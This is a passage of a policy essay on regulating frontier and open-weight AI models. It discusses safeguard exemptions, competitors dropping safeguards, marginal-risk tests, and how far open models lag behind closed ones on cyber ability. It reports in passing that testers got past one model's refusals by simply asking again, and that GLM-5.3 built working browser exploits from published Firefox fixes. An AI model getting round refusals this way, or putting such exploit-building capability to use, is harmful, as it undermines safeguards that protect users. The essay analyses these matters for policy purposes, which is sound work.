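Letting a company skip outside testing is sensible for a minor update, where a second round would take weeks and probably find nothing. The company also can't use a competitor's reckless release as the reference for comparison. The danger is that small changes can add up over many updates, as with medical devices that each match their predecessor, and the outside testers who might notice are no longer involved. Comparing every later version with the same early model would limit this drift, provided the company also repeated the outside tests from time to time.

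Under the second clause, the code requires companies to protect a model's parameters from theft by hackers and insiders, but it exempts any model less capable than one that anyone can download. The reasoning is that a thief gains little by stealing something worse than what is already free. But the downloadable model doesn't have to be safe, so a single release without safeguards can end the security duty for every weaker model in the EU.

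*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a rough idea of the time involved, using an index of general ability. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 when its parameters came out on 4 November 2026, which was higher than Claude Fable 5, a model from June. If a regulator accepted this index as the test of "inferior", the duty to guard Fable 5 would have lasted about five months. However, a lower general score doesn't prove that a model is worse at everything. A stolen model that is unusually good at biology could be worth having even if a better all-round model were free. The code could compare the models separately for each risk, as it does for "similarly safe" models.

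### When a competitor drops its safeguards

Some companies have written a similar comparison into their own policies. In its 2025 update to the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risk landscape had changed. It would also have to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", and keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause as soon as it appeared.

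The case for the clause follows from the weakest-link rule. If a weapon-maker can already use an unguarded model, strict safeguards on a second model prevent little harm but still block legitimate questions from biologists and security researchers. They may also drive customers to the less careful company. A company that states this in its policy in advance, with conditions, is more honest than one that abandons its policy under pressure.

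The objection to calibrating rules to the weakest system is that the least careful company sets the level for everyone. In the next table, the same ten models drop their safeguards one at a time, each going from answering 2 percent of requests to answering 90 percent.

| Unguarded models | Chance that at least one answers | Added by the latest model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.3% | – |
| 1 | 91.7% | 73.4 points |
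| 2 | 99.1% | 7.5 points |
| 3 | 99.9% | 0.8 points |

The first company to drop its safeguards causes most of the increase in risk, so each company that follows can truthfully report that it added little. By the third, it would be hard to call the increase meaningful. But each follower makes the increase harder to reverse. If the other two companies had kept their safeguards, the first could restore its own and return the chance of an answer to 18.3 percent. If both had followed, the chance would stay at 99.1 percent even after the first restored its safeguards. An assessment of "overall risk" on the day of the change leaves this out.

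This objection is weaker if the first model was open-weight, because nobody can restore its safeguards once people have copies. The companies that followed then add only the harm their own models cause. But their decision still matters for the next, more dangerous generation of models, when they will have to decide whether to restore their safeguards.

OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than the competitor makes sense if some attackers only try the popular chatbots. If the weakest system alone determines the risk, any protection above that system's level is wasted. How much extra protection is worth the refusals depends on how many attackers try only the popular chatbots, and nobody seems to have good figures on that.

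Hirshleifer's theory offers some hope that companies won't all lower their standards to match one another. He showed that communities fall short of the ideal contribution by much less under the weakest-link rule than under summation, because nobody can count on others to make up for a shortfall. He thought this explained why disasters bring out so much unselfish behaviour. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) found in experiments that people behaved much as the theory predicted. But under the same rule, one participant who cares little about the result removes everyone else's reason to do more. Cooperation is also harder for companies in different countries, with different laws and products, than for neighbours in a flood.

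### What counts as already available

OpenAI's condition about overall risk is a version of the "marginal risk" test, which considers the extra harm a release makes possible beyond what people could already do with existing models, search engines and textbooks. The argument for the test is strongest for open-weight models, because blocking one means losing the benefits that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) lists: users can run these models privately and adapt them, the provider can't change or withdraw them, and some safety research needs access to the parameters. If a new open-weight model gives an attacker nothing new, a rule against it loses these benefits without improving safety.

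The result depends on what the tester counts as available. Suppose a company wants to release an open-weight model that matches a well-guarded closed one. The release adds nothing if the tester counts everything the closed model can do, but it may add a great deal if the tester counts only what an attacker can get the closed model to do. Comparing abilities alone therefore misses the difference between guarded and unguarded models, which the test was supposed to capture.

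Tests of ability can also overlook price. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that DeepSeek V4-Pro was about as good as Anthropic's Opus 4.5 on a set of short hacking tasks. On the tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore attempt about 45 times as many tasks with V4-Pro, even though a test of ability would show that it added nothing. V4-Pro occasionally refused, but the testers got round this by asking again.

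Open release also can't be undone, because copies of the model stay in circulation whatever the developer later learns. A hospital can switch off a bad eye-screening product, and the developer of a closed model can repair its safeguards or ban a user. A marginal-risk test for open-weight models therefore needs a wider safety margin than a test for a service that its developer can change.

### How much time does a head start buy?

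People who defend rules aimed at the frontier can accept most of this and reply that such rules give the public time to prepare. The first models with a dangerous ability come from a few companies that regulators can reach. If those companies guard their models well, the public has until an unguarded model catches up. Several groups have measured how long that takes.

Raschka counts back from the day a model's parameters became public to the first day a publicly available closed model had matched its score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind when its parameters came out a month earlier. The lag grows every day until the next open release, so 64 days better describes how long only closed models had this level of ability. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, but attackers can download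 Kimi, which is Chinese. Raschka notes that laboratories may have had private models at these levels earlier.

Open-weight models lag further behind closed ones in cybersecurity. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI put the lag at six to seven months (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). On Epoch's scale, the open-weight GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), while the closed leaders had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, caution that some of these scores rest on only a few tests. AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Its later *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) suggests the gap has broadly held, since Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose parameters came out in November, matched Anthropic's closed model from June on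 simulated network attacks.

The true lag may be longer than these figures suggest. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't train on. Even when the lag on an index is short, the difference can be large on the tasks that matter most. In July 2026 the American and British institutes tested Kimi K3 on 41 tasks on exploiting software, and it never achieved the most severe outcome, running code of its own choosing. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, achieved it on an average of 20 tasks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. However, AISI thinks its tests slightly underestimate open-weight models because it didn't tune its set-up to them.

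A head start of a few months can help defenders a lot. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected defenders of important software, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities with it. Fasano and colleagues write that others had comparable models about five months later. But finding a flaw protects users only once they receive the repaired software. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested the risk of this delay with the Firefox browser, whose developers publish each fix before they ship it. GLM-5.3 worked backwards from the published fixes and built attacks on six recent versions, using about $1,000 of computing. If a victim opened a web page, the attacker could read their files and steal saved passwords. Defenders who find flaws faster also publish more fixes for attackers to study, so the head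 start helps less wherever updates are slow.

The same months probably help less against biological weapons. A software company can release a fix within days, whereas building up vaccine production or stocks of protective equipment usually takes years. AISI also warns against applying its cyber results to other abilities, so a regulator can't assume that open-weight models are six months behind in biology.

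A rule aimed only at frontier systems gives no further protection once other systems catch up. In June 2026, American officials were still debating how Anthropic should release its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models when GLM-5.2 came out. *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (Axios, 2026) reported that GLM-5.2 rivalled Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at working as an agent, but CAISI found it well behind the strongest closed American models at hacking. Still, no American decision about Fable 5 could have changed the copies of GLM-5.2 that people had already downloaded.

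The alternative is a minimum standard that applies to any model above a fixed level of dangerous ability, including open-weight ones, and stays in force after the leaders have moved on. But a safeguard requirement in Brussels or Washington does not bind a company in Beijing unless that company wants to sell there, and a ban on using its model would mostly stop law-abiding people. Mozilla, which makes Firefox and campaigns for open models, reports in *The state of open source AI* (2026) that Washington debated a ban on open-weight models in 2026 and declined it. The report also describes small models in use, including speech models for te reo Māori and an app that diagnoses diseased cassava leaves on a farmer's phone. A minimum based on dangerous ability would not affect models that small. For large models, regulators depend partly on developers' own caution. Z.ai, for example, temporarily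 withheld the parameters of GLM-5.3 because of the model's hacking ability. A delay by a trailing company gives defenders as much time as an equal lead by the leading one.
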